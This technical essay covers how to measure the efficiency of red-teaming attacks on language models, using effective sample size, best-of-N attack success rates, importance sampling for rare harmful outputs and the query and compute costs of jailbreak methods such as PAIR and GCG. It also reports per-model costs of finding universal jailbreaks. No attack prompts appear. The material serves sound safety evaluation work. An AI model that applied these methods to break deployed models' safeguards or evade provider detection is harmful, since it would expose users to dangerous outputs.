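Pooling results across requests creates correlation even if every attempt is independent of the others on the same request. Let hᵢ be the chance of a hit on request i, and h the average chance. If the first attempt on a randomly chosen request is a hit, that request is probably one of the easier ones, and the second attempt is more likely to be a hit too. The covariance between two attempts on the same request is the variance of hᵢ, and the variance of one attempt is h(1 − h), so

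r = Var(hᵢ) / [h(1 − h)]

The Beta(a, b) distribution is a convenient model for the spread of hᵢ because its values fall between 0 and 1 and it can take many shapes. Its mean is h = a/(a + b) and its variance is h(1 − h)/(a + b + 1). Therefore r = 1/(a + b + 1), and the effective sample size of repeated attempts on one request never exceeds a + b + 1.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted this model to red-teaming data. Their method, SABER, uses results from a small attempt budget to predict the attack success rate at a large one. They tested all 12 combinations of three attack methods, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges on 159 requests from the HarmBench benchmark. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request to obtain reference values.

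Their fitted parameters imply values of r from 0.06 to 0.63, with ceilings from 17.7 down to 1.6. At 100 attempts per request, or 15,900 in total, the pooled data would be equivalent to about 250 to 2,400 independent attempts for estimating the average hit rate. The value of r depends heavily on the target. For an attack that randomly perturbs the text of a request, r was 0.28 against GPT-4.1-mini and 0.06 against Llama-3.1-8B with the same judge. A score based on pooled data therefore depends partly on how much the target's resistance varies between requests, which does not reflect the quality of the search method.

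The ESS depends even more on what the tester wants to know. The figures above treat the 159 requests as a sample from a wider population of harmful requests. If the tester only wants the average over exactly these 159, differences in difficulty add no uncertainty, because the data include every request with the same number of attempts. The ESS is then n/(1 − r), which is larger than n. For the text-perturbing attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the same 15,900 attempts are worth about 540 independent ones for estimating the average over the wider population, and about 22,000 for estimating the average over these 159 requests. Anyone publishing an ESS needs to state which average it refers to.

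Under the Beta model, the share of requests still without a hit after N attempts each is approximately

1 − ASR@N ≈ C · N⁻ᵃ

where C depends on a and b. Every tenfold increase in N multiplies the unbroken share by 10⁻ᵃ, which is 0.43 for a = 0.37 and 0.69 for a = 0.16. These are the fitted values for two of the attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack with the larger a had the lower success rate on the first attempt but had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. (One passage in the paper associates a small a with faster growth in risk, but the formula implies the opposite.)

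To predict ASR@1000, Feng and colleagues' method, SABER, estimates a from 100 attempts per request and extends the curve from the observed ASR@100. Its mean error over the 12 combinations was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed hit rate as its true one, had a mean error of 12.04 points. It fails because it predicts that a request with no hits in 100 attempts will never have one. In one combination, the true ASR@1000 was 92.6%, while SABER predicted 89.4% and the simpler method 77.2%.

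The Beta model passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine of the 12 combinations. The other three had too many requests on which the attack almost always or almost never worked. The model also implies that the attack eventually succeeds on every request, so Feng and colleagues propose an extension in which it never succeeds on some share of them.

The ceiling on ESS does not limit ASR. Bay and Yearick make this distinction using mathematics problems, where the counterpart of ASR is the share of problems with at least one correct answer. They analyzed logs in which two Llama-3 models answered each problem 10,000 times. The correlation caused by differences in difficulty was 0.41 to 0.61, so 10,000 answers to one problem were equivalent to about two independent answers for estimating average accuracy. But the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising with more attempts and reached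 98% or more.

They also estimated the correlation that remains after accounting for difficulty, which was about 0.0007 in five separate sessions with 256 answers per problem in each. Repeated responses to one fixed prompt are therefore almost perfectly independent for estimating that prompt's success rate, at least when the model's sampling randomness is on. The same should hold for harmful responses, because they are sampled the same way.

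For a fixed total budget, making one attempt on each of as many requests as possible gives the best estimate of the average hit rate in a wide population. But such data contain no information about r or a, which can only be estimated from repeated attempts on the same request. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues with 10,000 total attempts, making about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 requests gave the most precise estimate of a.

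### Weighted attempts

The reweighting method of Angell and colleagues is a form of *importance sampling*. The tester draws n responses from an altered model and gives each response y the weight w = p(y)/q(y), where p(y) is its probability under the target model and q(y) is its probability under the altered model. For example, a response that the alteration made ten times more likely gets a weight of one tenth.

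The weighted average of a test function is ΣwᵢYᵢ/Σwᵢ. If we treat the weights as fixed and the Yᵢ as independent with variance σ², its variance is σ²Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)². Dividing σ² by this gives

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

Kish used this formula for surveys whose respondents carry unequal weights, and Augustine Kong applied it to importance sampling in a 1992 technical note. With equal weights, the ESS is n. If 99 attempts have weight 1 and one has weight 100, the ESS is 3.9, because that one attempt dominates the average.

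Language-model researchers mostly use this ESS within sampling algorithms, to decide when to resample. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains that weighting complete texts suits language models poorly, since they write one token at a time. Sequential Monte Carlo instead updates the weights of several partial texts as they grow. When the weights become too unequal, it resamples by copying heavily weighted texts and dropping those with little weight. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) describes a common rule, which is to resample when the ESS falls below a chosen fraction of the number of texts. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) applies this rule to ten hypotheses written in ordinary language, resampling when the ESS falls below five.

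The formula measures only how unequal the weights are. After resampling, the weights are normally equal again, so the ESS returns to its maximum even if several of the ten texts are now copies of one another. For an attacker that makes near-copies, the formula would have to be combined with one of the formulas for correlated attempts.

Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, come closer to red-teaming. They search for prompts that elicit a specified behavior from very small transformers with a two-token vocabulary. They generate 5,000 long sequences once and reweight them for each candidate distribution of prompts, so the search makes no further calls to the model. They report ESS as a diagnostic for the reweighting and compare their method with others by how well the resulting prompts work.

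The diagnostic matters because reweighting a fixed set becomes less reliable as prompts get longer. In the simplest setting, each sequence behaves like tosses of a coin with an unknown bias p, and a prompt of m ones gives it a weight of pᵐ. With the distribution of biases used in that setting, the formula gives an ESS of about 1,580 out of 5,000 for prompts of 6 tokens and about 560 for prompts of 50.

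### Where the weight formula fails

In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2022), Elvira, Martino and Robert retraced the derivation of the formula and concluded that it relies on too many approximations to reliably estimate the true ESS. One problem is that the formula no longer includes the test function.

The ESS formula can give absurd results for rare failures. Suppose the target produces a harmful response once in 10,000 times, and a tester draws 500 responses from it directly. All the weights are 1, so the ESS is 500, although 95% of such samples contain no harmful response. Now suppose an altered model produces harmful responses half the time, without changing the relative probabilities among harmful responses or among harmless ones. In a sample of 500 from this model, about half the responses are harmful and have a weight of 0.0002, while the rest have a weight of about 2. The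 formula gives this sample an ESS of about 250, half that of the direct sample. But it estimates the failure probability with a relative standard error of 4.5%, and matching that precision by sampling the target directly would take about five million responses.

A better diagnostic for a failure probability is E, which is (Σw)²/Σw² computed over the hits alone. The relative variance of the estimated probability is about 1/E − 1/n. Here E is 250 and n is 500, so the relative variance is about 0.002, and its square root is the 4.5%.

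No diagnostic computed from the sample can detect large weights that the sample has missed. For example, a type of response might make up 10% of the target's output but only one in 100,000 of the altered model's responses. A sample of 500 from the altered model would almost certainly miss it. All 500 weights would then be about 0.9, the ESS would be at its maximum of 500, and the estimate would leave out a tenth of the target's behavior. If one such response appeared in the sample, its weight would be 10,000 and the ESS would fall to about 1.

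Chatterjee and Diaconis proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2018) that, under fairly general conditions, the required number of draws is roughly the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the sampling distribution is from the one of interest. They also showed that checks based on the sample variance can pass with far too few draws. The exponential is a serious obstacle for text because divergence accumulates token by token. A divergence of 0.05 per token adds up to 10 over 200 tokens, which requires about e¹⁰, or 22,000, draws.

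When the goal is to estimate the probability of failure, the distribution of interest is the failure distribution. Its divergence from the target's output distribution is ln(1/p(S)), so direct sampling needs about 1/p(S) draws. An altered model helps only if it is closer to the failure distribution than the target is. Making it as unsafe as possible can make sampling less efficient if its harmful responses differ from those the target would give.

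### Rare harmful responses in five models

Angell and colleagues designed their estimator around this trade-off. They keep the weights from becoming extreme by blending the altered model with the target, or by letting the target take over after the first part of a response. They use 10% of the requests to choose, from many candidate settings, the one that appears closest to the failure distribution, and then apply it to all of the requests. In their tests, the chosen setting had a lower error than the alternatives for every model.

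The first experiment measured how much ordinary sampling misses. For each of five models, the table shows the share of 313 harmful requests that drew at least one harmful response.

| Target model | One response, no randomness | 10,000 random responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

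Which model ranks as safer can depend on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie when each gives a single response without random sampling. With random sampling, Llama at first gives harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen, but after 1,000 samples per request it has done so for more requests.

Angell and colleagues also used the 10,000 responses as the reference for their weighted estimates, which used 1,000 or 500 responses per request. The weighted estimates generally agreed with the reference, which is the basis for the claim of 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They do not report an ESS, but taken at face value, their result means that each weighted response is worth 10 to 20 ordinary ones, so ESS per query can be far above 1 when the tester can change the sampling distribution.

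The factor is approximate because the reference is noisy too. If the true probability of a harmful response is one in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 responses contain none, and the comparison leaves out requests for which that happened. For the rarest failures, the real saving could be much larger than 20-fold, or the weighted estimate could be wrong, and the reference is too small to show which. In a second experiment, on sycophancy and hallucination in two of the models, the method gained more where failures were rarer.

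Their last experiment predicts the worst risk among unseen requests, and grouping matters here too. They pooled 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, 25 per request, and randomly assigned 30% to an evaluation set and the rest to a simulated deployment. Almost every request would then have rewordings in both sets. The predictions were accurate, but a fairer test of unseen requests would keep all rewordings of a request in the same set.

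The method needs access to the target's weights, both to build the altered model and to calculate probabilities. Most red-teamers working through a public interface can do neither, so their attempts have no importance weights and the weight formula does not apply.

### Choosing a formula

| Kind of data | Formula for ESS | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| One sequence of edited prompts | n/τ | The run must be much longer than τ |
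| One group of n attempts, such as prompts from one template | n/(1 + (n − 1)r) | Never more than 1/r |
| Several groups of m attempts, such as pooled requests | n/(1 + (m − 1)r) | Assumes that the groups are a sample from a wider population |
| Weighted draws, for a general average | (Σw)²/Σw² | Ignores the test function and any large weights not yet drawn |
| Weighted draws, for a failure probability | h(1 − h) divided by the variance of the estimate | Can be far above n, and large missed weights still distort it |

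## Counting the cost of a query

A method can reach a large ESS simply by making a great many queries. ESS per query removes this advantage:

ESS per query = n/(τQ)

Here n/τ is the ESS of the n attempts in the average, and Q is the number of responses the target model generated from start to finish. For grouped or weighted attempts, the ESS formula that fits the data replaces n/τ.

Q can be much larger than n because it also includes discarded warm-up attempts, rejected candidate prompts, repeated responses to one prompt, and queries spent on training an attacker model or choosing settings. Suppose an attacker with τ = 19 tests three candidates at each step and keeps one. It runs 100 warm-up steps and then 1,000 steps that count. The ESS is 53 and Q is 3,300, so the score is 0.016. Dividing the ESS by the 1,000 kept attempts instead would give 0.053.

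If setup takes F queries and each of the n later steps takes κ, the score is n/[τ(F + κn)]. The score rises toward 1/(τκ) as the run gets longer, so two testers can publish different scores for the same method if their runs differ in length. They can avoid this by reporting F and κ separately.

### Variance times cost

Simulation researchers have used this kind of score since the 1960s. In their 1964 textbook *Monte Carlo Methods*, John Hammersley and David Handscomb defined a method's efficiency as inversely proportional to the product of its estimate's variance and the work needed to produce the estimate. A method that halves the variance can therefore take twice the work and be equally efficient, because averaging twice as many independent draws would also halve the variance. Peter Glynn and Ward Whitt proved in 1992 that, when the total amount of work is fixed and large, the same product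 determines the error even if the work per draw is random.

In red-teaming, a budget of C queries pays for C/κ attempts, if we ignore setup. The variance of the average is then σ²τκ/C, and multiplying by the cost C and inverting gives

efficiency = 1/(σ²τκ)

ESS per query is 1/(τκ), which omits σ², the variance of a single attempt. The omission doesn't affect comparisons between methods that sample the same distribution and average the same test function, because σ² is then equal for all of them. Markov chain samplers usually meet this condition, since researchers compare them on one agreed distribution.

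Red-teaming methods usually estimate different quantities, so no single efficiency score can show which did better. Suppose one attacker has a hit rate of 10% and another 50%, and each collects 100 effective samples with the same number of queries. Their ESS per query is equal. The standard error of the hit rate is 3 percentage points for the first attacker and 5 for the second, which is 30% and 10% of their respective hit rates. The first estimate is therefore more precise in absolute terms, but the second is more precise in relative terms.

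Markov chain researchers often report ESS per second or per density evaluation, which is one calculation of the function that defines the distribution. *Parallel, black-box and gradient-free inference for correlated & multimodal distributions* (Karamanis and Beutler, 2020) describes a sampler for which the number of steps would be a poor measure of computation. It accepts a new point at every step, but it first has to find an interval to draw from, which takes a varying number of evaluations. If the initial guess at the interval's width is λ times too small, widening it takes on the order of λ extra evaluations. The software tunes the guess over the first ten or so iterations and then keeps it constant. The number of steps would also be a poor measure for an attacker that tries several candidates before settling on its next prompt.

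### When setup pays for itself

Method A makes small random edits. Its τ is 19 and it uses one query per step, so it needs 19 queries per effective sample. Method B makes larger changes using an attacker model. Its τ is 4 and it uses three queries per step, so it needs 12 queries per effective sample, plus 2,000 queries for setup. For m effective samples, A needs 19m queries and B needs 2,000 + 12m. The totals are equal at m = 2,000/7, or about 286.

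| Effective samples wanted | Queries for A | Queries for B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,900 | 3,200 |
| 286 | 5,434 | 5,432 |
| 400 | 7,600 | 6,800 |
| 1,000 | 19,000 | 14,000 |

A tester who wants to estimate the hit rate to within ten percentage points needs at most 100 effective samples, which A can supply with fewer queries than B. Estimating it to within five points can take up to 400 effective samples, and at that number B uses fewer queries. If one setup serves 20 harmful requests, B uses fewer queries once each request needs 15 effective samples. If every new target model needs its own setup, the tester must repeat the 2,000 setup queries for each one.

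The counts so far leave out attacker-model calls. Suppose that B makes one such call per step, that A makes none, and that each call counts as p target queries. B makes four calls per effective sample, so it now uses the equivalent of 12 + 4p target queries per effective sample after setup. At p = 1 this is 16, and B doesn't break even with A until 667 effective samples, even if its setup uses no attacker calls. At p = 2 it is 20, and B's total stays above A's however long the run. The two methods use the same number per effective sample at p = 1.75, so B can break even only if p is below that.

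The result depends on A's edits requiring no attacker calls. If A also needed an attacker call for each edit, its running cost would be 19 + 19p. At p = 1, B would break even at just 91 effective samples.

Values of p above 1.75 are realistic when p is measured in computation. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) measured the computation used by PAIR, a method in which an attacker model rewrites the prompt after seeing the target's response. With a 13-billion-parameter attacker and an 8-billion-parameter target, one rewriting step took as much computation as sampling 35 responses, though the figures in the paper's appendix imply about 26. With a small attacker and a much larger target, p could be well below 1.

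### Choosing a unit

| Unit | Reason to use it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Target queries | Anyone can count them, even for a closed model | Attacker calls, judging, response length, searches run on other models |
| Attacker-model calls | They can be most of the work | The attacker's size, and prompts written without a model |
| Tokens | Long prompts and responses count for more | Differences in model size |
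| Floating-point operations | One scale for every model, whatever the hardware | Past work on ready-made prompts |
| Money | Covers everything the tester buys | Free tools, unpaid labor, changes in price |

Target queries also matter for security. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) points out that each call to a deployed model gives its provider another chance to notice the attack and intervene. The provider cannot see computation that runs on the attacker's own machines.

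Counting queries to the target can understate how much computation a method uses, because the method can do its searching on another model. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) optimized prompts on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and then tried them on one with 8 billion. The prompts worked on 15% of requests, and optimizing them took no queries to the larger model. A method can also do a lot of computation on the target without generating a response. At each step, the gradient-based method GCG runs the target on 128 candidate prompts and then generates one response. At the lengths Ehghaghi and colleagues report, evaluating the candidates takes roughly 50 times as much computation as generating the response.

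Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore measure an attack's compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are basic arithmetic steps. They borrow the idea from the *work factor* in computer security, the effort an adversary needs to break a system. Processing L tokens with a model of N parameters takes about 2NL operations, and a backward pass, which computes gradients, takes about twice as many. They add up the operations used by the target, the attacker model and the judge, and plot the share of requests for which the attack succeeds against the total. Running time would be less stable because it can vary by orders of magnitude with the hardware and how the software batches work.

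Counting operations instead of queries can reverse a ranking of attacks. One study compared PAIR with a method that inserts each request into randomly chosen templates. On Qwen3-4B, PAIR succeeded on 98% of requests within ten queries, and the templates succeeded on 86%. But PAIR needed 31 trillion operations per request to succeed on half of them, while the templates needed 21 trillion. The ranking also reversed on two of the other models, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Tulu 3.

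Ehghaghi and colleagues report about 2,000 tokens of input for the judge and about 250 tokens per response. If the target is the same size as the judge, judging a response would take about eight times as much computation as generating it. By their formula, one judgment takes at least 29 trillion operations, which is more than many of the published totals. This leaves some doubt about those totals, including the ones for PAIR and the templates.

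A FLOP count also leaves out work done earlier. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, observe that a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as a zero-FLOP attack. A more practical problem with closed models is that outsiders seldom know the number of parameters.

The unit affects how many responses an attacker should draw for each prompt. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) studies attacks that vary a request at random and sample M responses to each variation. Let p now be the chance that a response to a given variation is harmful. The chance that M responses to one variation all fail is the average of (1 − p)ᴹ over variations. This is never smaller than the Mth power of the average of 1 − p, which is the chance that single responses to M separate variations all fail. If every query counts the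 same, the attacker should therefore draw one response per variation.

Counting computation changes the best number of responses per prompt, M, because the model has to process each new prompt but can reuse that work for repeated responses. If processing a prompt takes as much computation as generating g responses, the best M in the paper's fitted model is 2.6 at g = 0.4, 4.3 at g = 1 and 9.1 at g = 4.

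ESS leads to a similar rule. If responses to the same prompt have correlation r, the number per prompt that gives the most ESS for the computation is

M = √[g(1 − r)/r]

Survey statisticians use the same formula to decide how many people to interview in each neighborhood, with travel as the fixed cost. At g = 1 and r = 0.1, the best M is 3. If one unit of computation is the amount needed to produce one response, three responses per prompt give an ESS of 0.63 per unit, compared with 0.5 for a single response. ESS per query, however, is higher with a single response per prompt (1) than with three (0.83).

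Expressing all of these costs in money makes them comparable, but prices change, and the total may leave out skilled labor. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, says that breaking one model's safeguards on a narrow set of biological requests took about five hours, and that robustness varies widely between domains and providers.

The best practice for reporting ESS per query is probably to publish the raw counts of target queries, attacker calls, and tokens each model read and wrote. Readers can then apply their own prices, which they cannot do with a single total in dollars or FLOPs.

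### Other scores that include effort

**Cost per success.** Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, propose a defense in which the model reasons about the whole conversation before it answers. To measure how much harder this makes an attack, they compute

cost per success = average effort per request / ASR

and divide the result by the same figure for the undefended model. The unit of effort depends on the attack and can be conversation turns, whole attempts or search iterations. Ratios for a single attack are therefore meaningful, but costs for different attacks are not comparable.

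The measure does not depend on the query cap B if attempts are independent, each has probability h of being a hit, and the attacker stops at the first hit or after B queries. The average effort is then [1 − (1 − h)ᴮ]/h queries, and dividing it by the ASR, 1 − (1 − h)ᴮ, gives 1/h.

Cost per success and ESS per query measure different things, as the two-state chain with τ = 19 shows. After a miss, the chain takes 100 queries on average to reach its next hit. Over a long run, it averages 10 queries per hit, because hits cluster, but it needs 19 queries per effective sample. Independent attempts with the same 10% hit rate would average 10 queries per hit both after a miss and over a long run, and would need only one query per effective sample.

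Dividing by the ASR also makes the result unstable when successes are rare. Miah and colleagues report that the final version of TRACE multiplied the cost per success of one attack by 122, and an earlier version by 83. They tested 120 requests, so the ASRs of 1.7% and 2.5% correspond to two and three successes, and that one success accounts for most of the difference between the two multipliers.

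**Step-discounted ASR.** Menon and Cheng give each request a score of

Z = max{0, S − c(K/N)²}

and average the scores over requests. S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, K is the number of target calls after the first, and N is the most that K can be. They set c to 0.2, so a success scores between 0.8 and 1.

This penalty is mild, and it depends on how much of its own limit a method used. In Menon and Cheng's tests, the limit was 20 iterations for PAIR and 250 for GCG, so a success on PAIR's last iteration loses as much as one on GCG's last. PAIR's ASRs on three target models were 17%, 31% and 60%, and its discounted scores were 13.6%, 24.8% and 48%. Each discounted score is exactly four fifths of the ASR because, as Menon and Cheng explain, PAIR used all 20 iterations, so every success received the full penalty. PAIR's discounted score therefore adds no information to its ASR. For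 GCG, they counted steps only up to its best candidate, although the method always ran to the end. A tester comparing methods would learn more from the ASR and the actual number of queries.

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) ranks target models by how much an attacker would have to spend to break their safeguards. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on four models. They call a combination a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Their simplest measure is the money they spent per universal jailbreak found, which was $58 for Grok 4.5 (63 found) and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (18 found). They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

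They also give a more elaborate estimate, which contains an effective sample size:

cost = c̄ × [K₁ + s̄(K − K₁)] × V/Σw × D

The attacker tries each of V candidates on K₁ = 8 requests. On average, a share s̄ of the candidates pass this screen and get the full test of K = 103 requests. The average price of an attempt is c̄. If w is a candidate's chance of passing both stages, V/Σw is the expected number of candidates the attacker must try to get one that passes. The last factor, D, corrects for near-duplicates. It is the ESS of the candidates weighted by w, (Σw)²/Σw², divided by a smaller ESS that also accounts for how many techniques each pair has in common.

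If ten candidates have equal weight, the rest have none, and every pair has an overlap of 0.5, D is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. This is the same formula as the design effect for grouped attempts, with the overlap in techniques replacing the correlation. Of the published scores described here, this score is the closest to ESS per query, but it ranks target models. Also, candidates that share techniques may not succeed on the same requests.

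It is also doubtful that D belongs in this formula. The attacker in the model tries candidates in random order, so with W working candidates among V, it finds the first one after (V + 1)/(W + 1) tries on average, whether or not the working candidates resemble one another. Resemblance would matter if the attacker avoided variations on failed candidates. It also makes W/V a less reliable estimate of the success rate among new candidates, which is the problem ESS was designed to measure.

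The two figures can rank domains differently. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $24 for cyberattacks, Grok's weakest domain. In the elaborate estimate, the cost for cyberattacks is $206, the highest of the four domains in which Grok had a universal jailbreak, and the cost for chemical weapons is the lowest, at $102. The formulas differ in several ways, so near-duplicates may not be the reason for the different rankings. The announcement also says that $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain, but according to the technical report, a jailbreak had to be universal in only one domain, and the random search found none for Grok in biology.

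For models where they found no universal jailbreak, Timm and colleagues set Σw to 3, roughly the largest expected number of successes consistent with that result at 95% confidence. This gives a lower bound of $14,200 on the average cost of finding one, though a lucky attacker could pay much less. At the success rate implied by that bound, spending a tenth as much would give about a 10% chance of finding one.

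The ranking of the models is more stable than the dollar costs. Without the screening stage, the median cost over the five domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to $3,300 for Gemini. But Grok remained the cheapest to break and Gemini the second cheapest at every setting Timm and colleagues tried. They say the dollar figures apply to an attacker with their tools, and are only a guide to relative difficulty for anyone else.

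### Dividing a fixed budget

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a red-teamer should buy many prompts from a cheap attacker model or fewer from an expensive one to find the single prompt most likely to draw a specified harmful output. The cheap model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the expensive one was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was assumed to cost 10 to 100 times as much. The budget covered 10,000 to 90,000 Haiku prompts, or correspondingly fewer from Sonnet.

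To choose between them, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 1,000 prompts from each writer and measured the probability p that each prompt would produce the output. They converted each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Among the most dangerous prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls roughly linearly as ψ increases. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to predict the highest score in a much larger set of prompts.

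Over 223 combinations of sample size, budget and price, the forecast picked the better writer 63% of the time. Always picking the writer that won more often would have been right 54% of the time. When the two writers' best prompts differed in probability by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. In one example, Sonnet's best prompts were more dangerous and improved faster as the number of prompts grew, but buying ten times as many prompts from Haiku was still better, as forecast.

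ESS per query could not have helped with this choice. It equals 1 whenever the prompts are independent and the target answers each one once, whichever model writes them. The models differ in price and in the distribution of their prompts, and ESS per query includes neither. The study's budget covers writing the prompts but not sending them to the target. Haiku's 50,000 prompts need ten times as many calls to the target as Sonnet's 5,000, so including the cost of those calls could reverse the choice.

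Beyer and colleagues studied a different trade-off, between improving a prompt and sampling more responses to it. They ran five attack methods on four models, saved the prompt from every step, and sampled many responses to each, so they could work out afterward what any division of computation between the two would have achieved. One improvement step took as much computation as sampling 35 to 392 responses, depending on the method. Most of the methods sampled only one response at the end, which for GCG took less than 0.01% of the computation.

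Shifting computation from improving prompts to sampling responses raised the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 37 percentage points for the same total computation, or reached the same ASR with up to 100 times less. Stopping the improvement early and sampling 100 to 200 responses took the least computation to match the harm that the original methods achieved. This is probably because the improvement steps often achieved little. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently produced better prompts with more steps. GCG's steps mainly reduced refusals and did not make the other responses more harmful.

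Spreading the responses over prompts from the whole run made little difference compared with taking them all from the final prompt. It should have mattered more if the prompts had differed greatly in quality. The prompts within a run may have been near-copies, although with GCG the advantage of later prompts could also have offset the benefit of variety.

The plan that saves computation uses 100 to 200 times as many target queries as GCG's original plan, because it generates 100 to 200 responses per request instead of one. For a developer testing its own model, computation matters more than the number of queries, so this plan is better. But an outsider who tries the finished prompts on someone else's model has to pay for each response and risks detection with every query.

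## Which red-teaming methods the metric fits

The formula n/τ requires a run to settle into a steady pattern, with the same average behavior in every later stretch, and only some red-teaming methods produce such runs. For each main family of methods, the table shows whether the attempts form a stationary sequence, what the methods sample from, and how a tester can get an effective sample size (ESS) from them.

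| Family | Stationary? | What it samples from | How to get the ESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated responses to one prompt | Yes, from the first attempt | The target's responses to that prompt | n, because τ = 1 |
| Edits that a fixed rule accepts or rejects (Metropolis–Hastings) | Yes, after a warm-up | A distribution that the tester chooses | n/τ, with weights if the tester wants averages over another distribution |
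| Copying promising attempts and dropping others (splitting) | No, but the method keeps track of probabilities | A reference distribution, through weights or levels | Variance across complete runs |
| Refining prompts, stopping at the first hit, training an attacker | No | Nothing fixed | Only by changing the question |

### Repeated responses to one prompt

The simplest method sends one prompt n times with the target's randomness switched on. The responses are independent, so τ = 1 and the ESS is n for every test function. Each response takes one query, so ESS per query is 1 whether the prompt draws a harmful response half the time or once in 10,000 tries.

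The score is correct, but it measures absolute precision, which is of little use for rare failures. At a hit rate of one in 10,000, a run of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of containing no hits.

Computing the ESS over hits alone makes the score informative. Each hit is an independent draw from the failure distribution, and n responses contain nh hits on average, so the score becomes the hit rate h, which is 0.5 for the first prompt and 0.0001 for the second. For a correlated sequence with rare hits, the equivalent score is about h/τ. With m effective hits, the estimated hit rate has a relative error of about 1/√m.

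Most queries to a well-defended target return near-identical refusals. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) describes a method that avoids generating all of them in full. It starts many short partial responses and extends only those that look promising and differ from one another. It matches the attack success rate of large-scale independent sampling with 8% to 29% of the computation. But the method doesn't track how probable the responses it keeps were, so they are not a sample from any known distribution. A tester can count the failures found this way but cannot compute a failure rate or an ESS from them.

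### Edits with a rule for rejection

Metropolis–Hastings is the standard way to build a Markov chain with a chosen stationary distribution, π. From the current prompt x, it proposes an edited prompt x′ with probability Q(x′|x) and moves there with probability

A = min{1, π(x′)Q(x|x′) / [π(x)Q(x′|x)]}

If the sampler rejects the edit, it records the current text x again, and the repeat counts as an attempt. This rule makes moves from x to x′ as frequent in the long run as moves from x′ to x, so π stays unchanged. The rule uses only the ratio of π(x′) to π(x), so it works even though nobody can add up π over all possible texts. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) gives two conditions for convergence. The proposals must eventually be able to reach any set of texts that has positive probability under π, and the chain must not return to the same text at fixed intervals.

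*BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) uses the algorithm to reconstruct trivia questions from their answers. Given the answer "Roger Federer", π is higher for questions that read naturally and are likely to make a small Llama model give that answer. Each proposal replaces one or two tokens (60% of the time), inserts one (20%) or deletes one (20%). The Q terms correct for edits that are easier to make than to undo. For example, deleting a rare word only requires picking its position, while restoring it also requires drawing the same word again.

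Their chains accept about 2% of proposals. Even if every accepted question were unrelated to the one before it, and the acceptance rate were the same everywhere, the correlation at lag k would be 0.98ᵏ and the autocorrelation time τ would be 99. The edits change only a word or two, so τ is probably far higher for a feature such as the topic.

Nando Tezoh and colleagues nevertheless consider the sampler well mixed, because chains with two different kinds of proposal reached the same average log-probability over 371 answers. But all of these chains started from questions written by one model, and chains that never left their first topic could also pass this test. The results include only the last question from each chain, so each chain provides at most one independent draw, and ESS per step is at most one divided by the chain's length.

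Slow mixing is a general risk with text. Karan and Du list red-teaming among the tasks that amount to sampling from a reweighted language model. They warn that the chain can take exponentially many steps to converge, and that long token sequences make this worse. Suppose getting from one type of failure to another takes five edits, each of which looks bad on its own. If the chain accepts each edit with probability 2%, it accepts all five in a row about three times in a billion.

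Their own sampler, built for reasoning problems, reduces the risk by growing a text in blocks. After adding each block, it runs N Metropolis–Hastings steps that rewrite the text from a random point onward, so every stage starts from a text that already suits the previous stage. For a text of T tokens built in blocks of B tokens, the rewriting generates about NT(T/B + 1)/4 tokens. With 1,000 tokens, blocks of 100 and 10 steps per block, it generates about 27,500 tokens for one finished sample.

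### When the target answers at random

A red-teamer could choose π(x) ∝ p(x)h(x), where p(x) is the probability of prompt x under a reference distribution and h(x) is the chance that the target's response to it is a hit. Prompts would then appear in proportion to the failures they account for. However, the acceptance ratio contains h(x), which cannot be observed directly when the target samples its responses at random, so the red-teamer has to estimate it from K responses to each proposed prompt.

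Statisticians solve this with the *pseudo-marginal* method, which Mark Beaumont introduced in 2003 and Christophe Andrieu and Gareth Roberts analyzed in 2009. The share of hits among the K responses replaces h(x) in the acceptance ratio. The chain keeps the estimate for its current prompt, without recomputing it, until it moves to a new prompt. The stationary distribution is then exact, even with K = 1, as long as the estimates are never negative and are correct on average.

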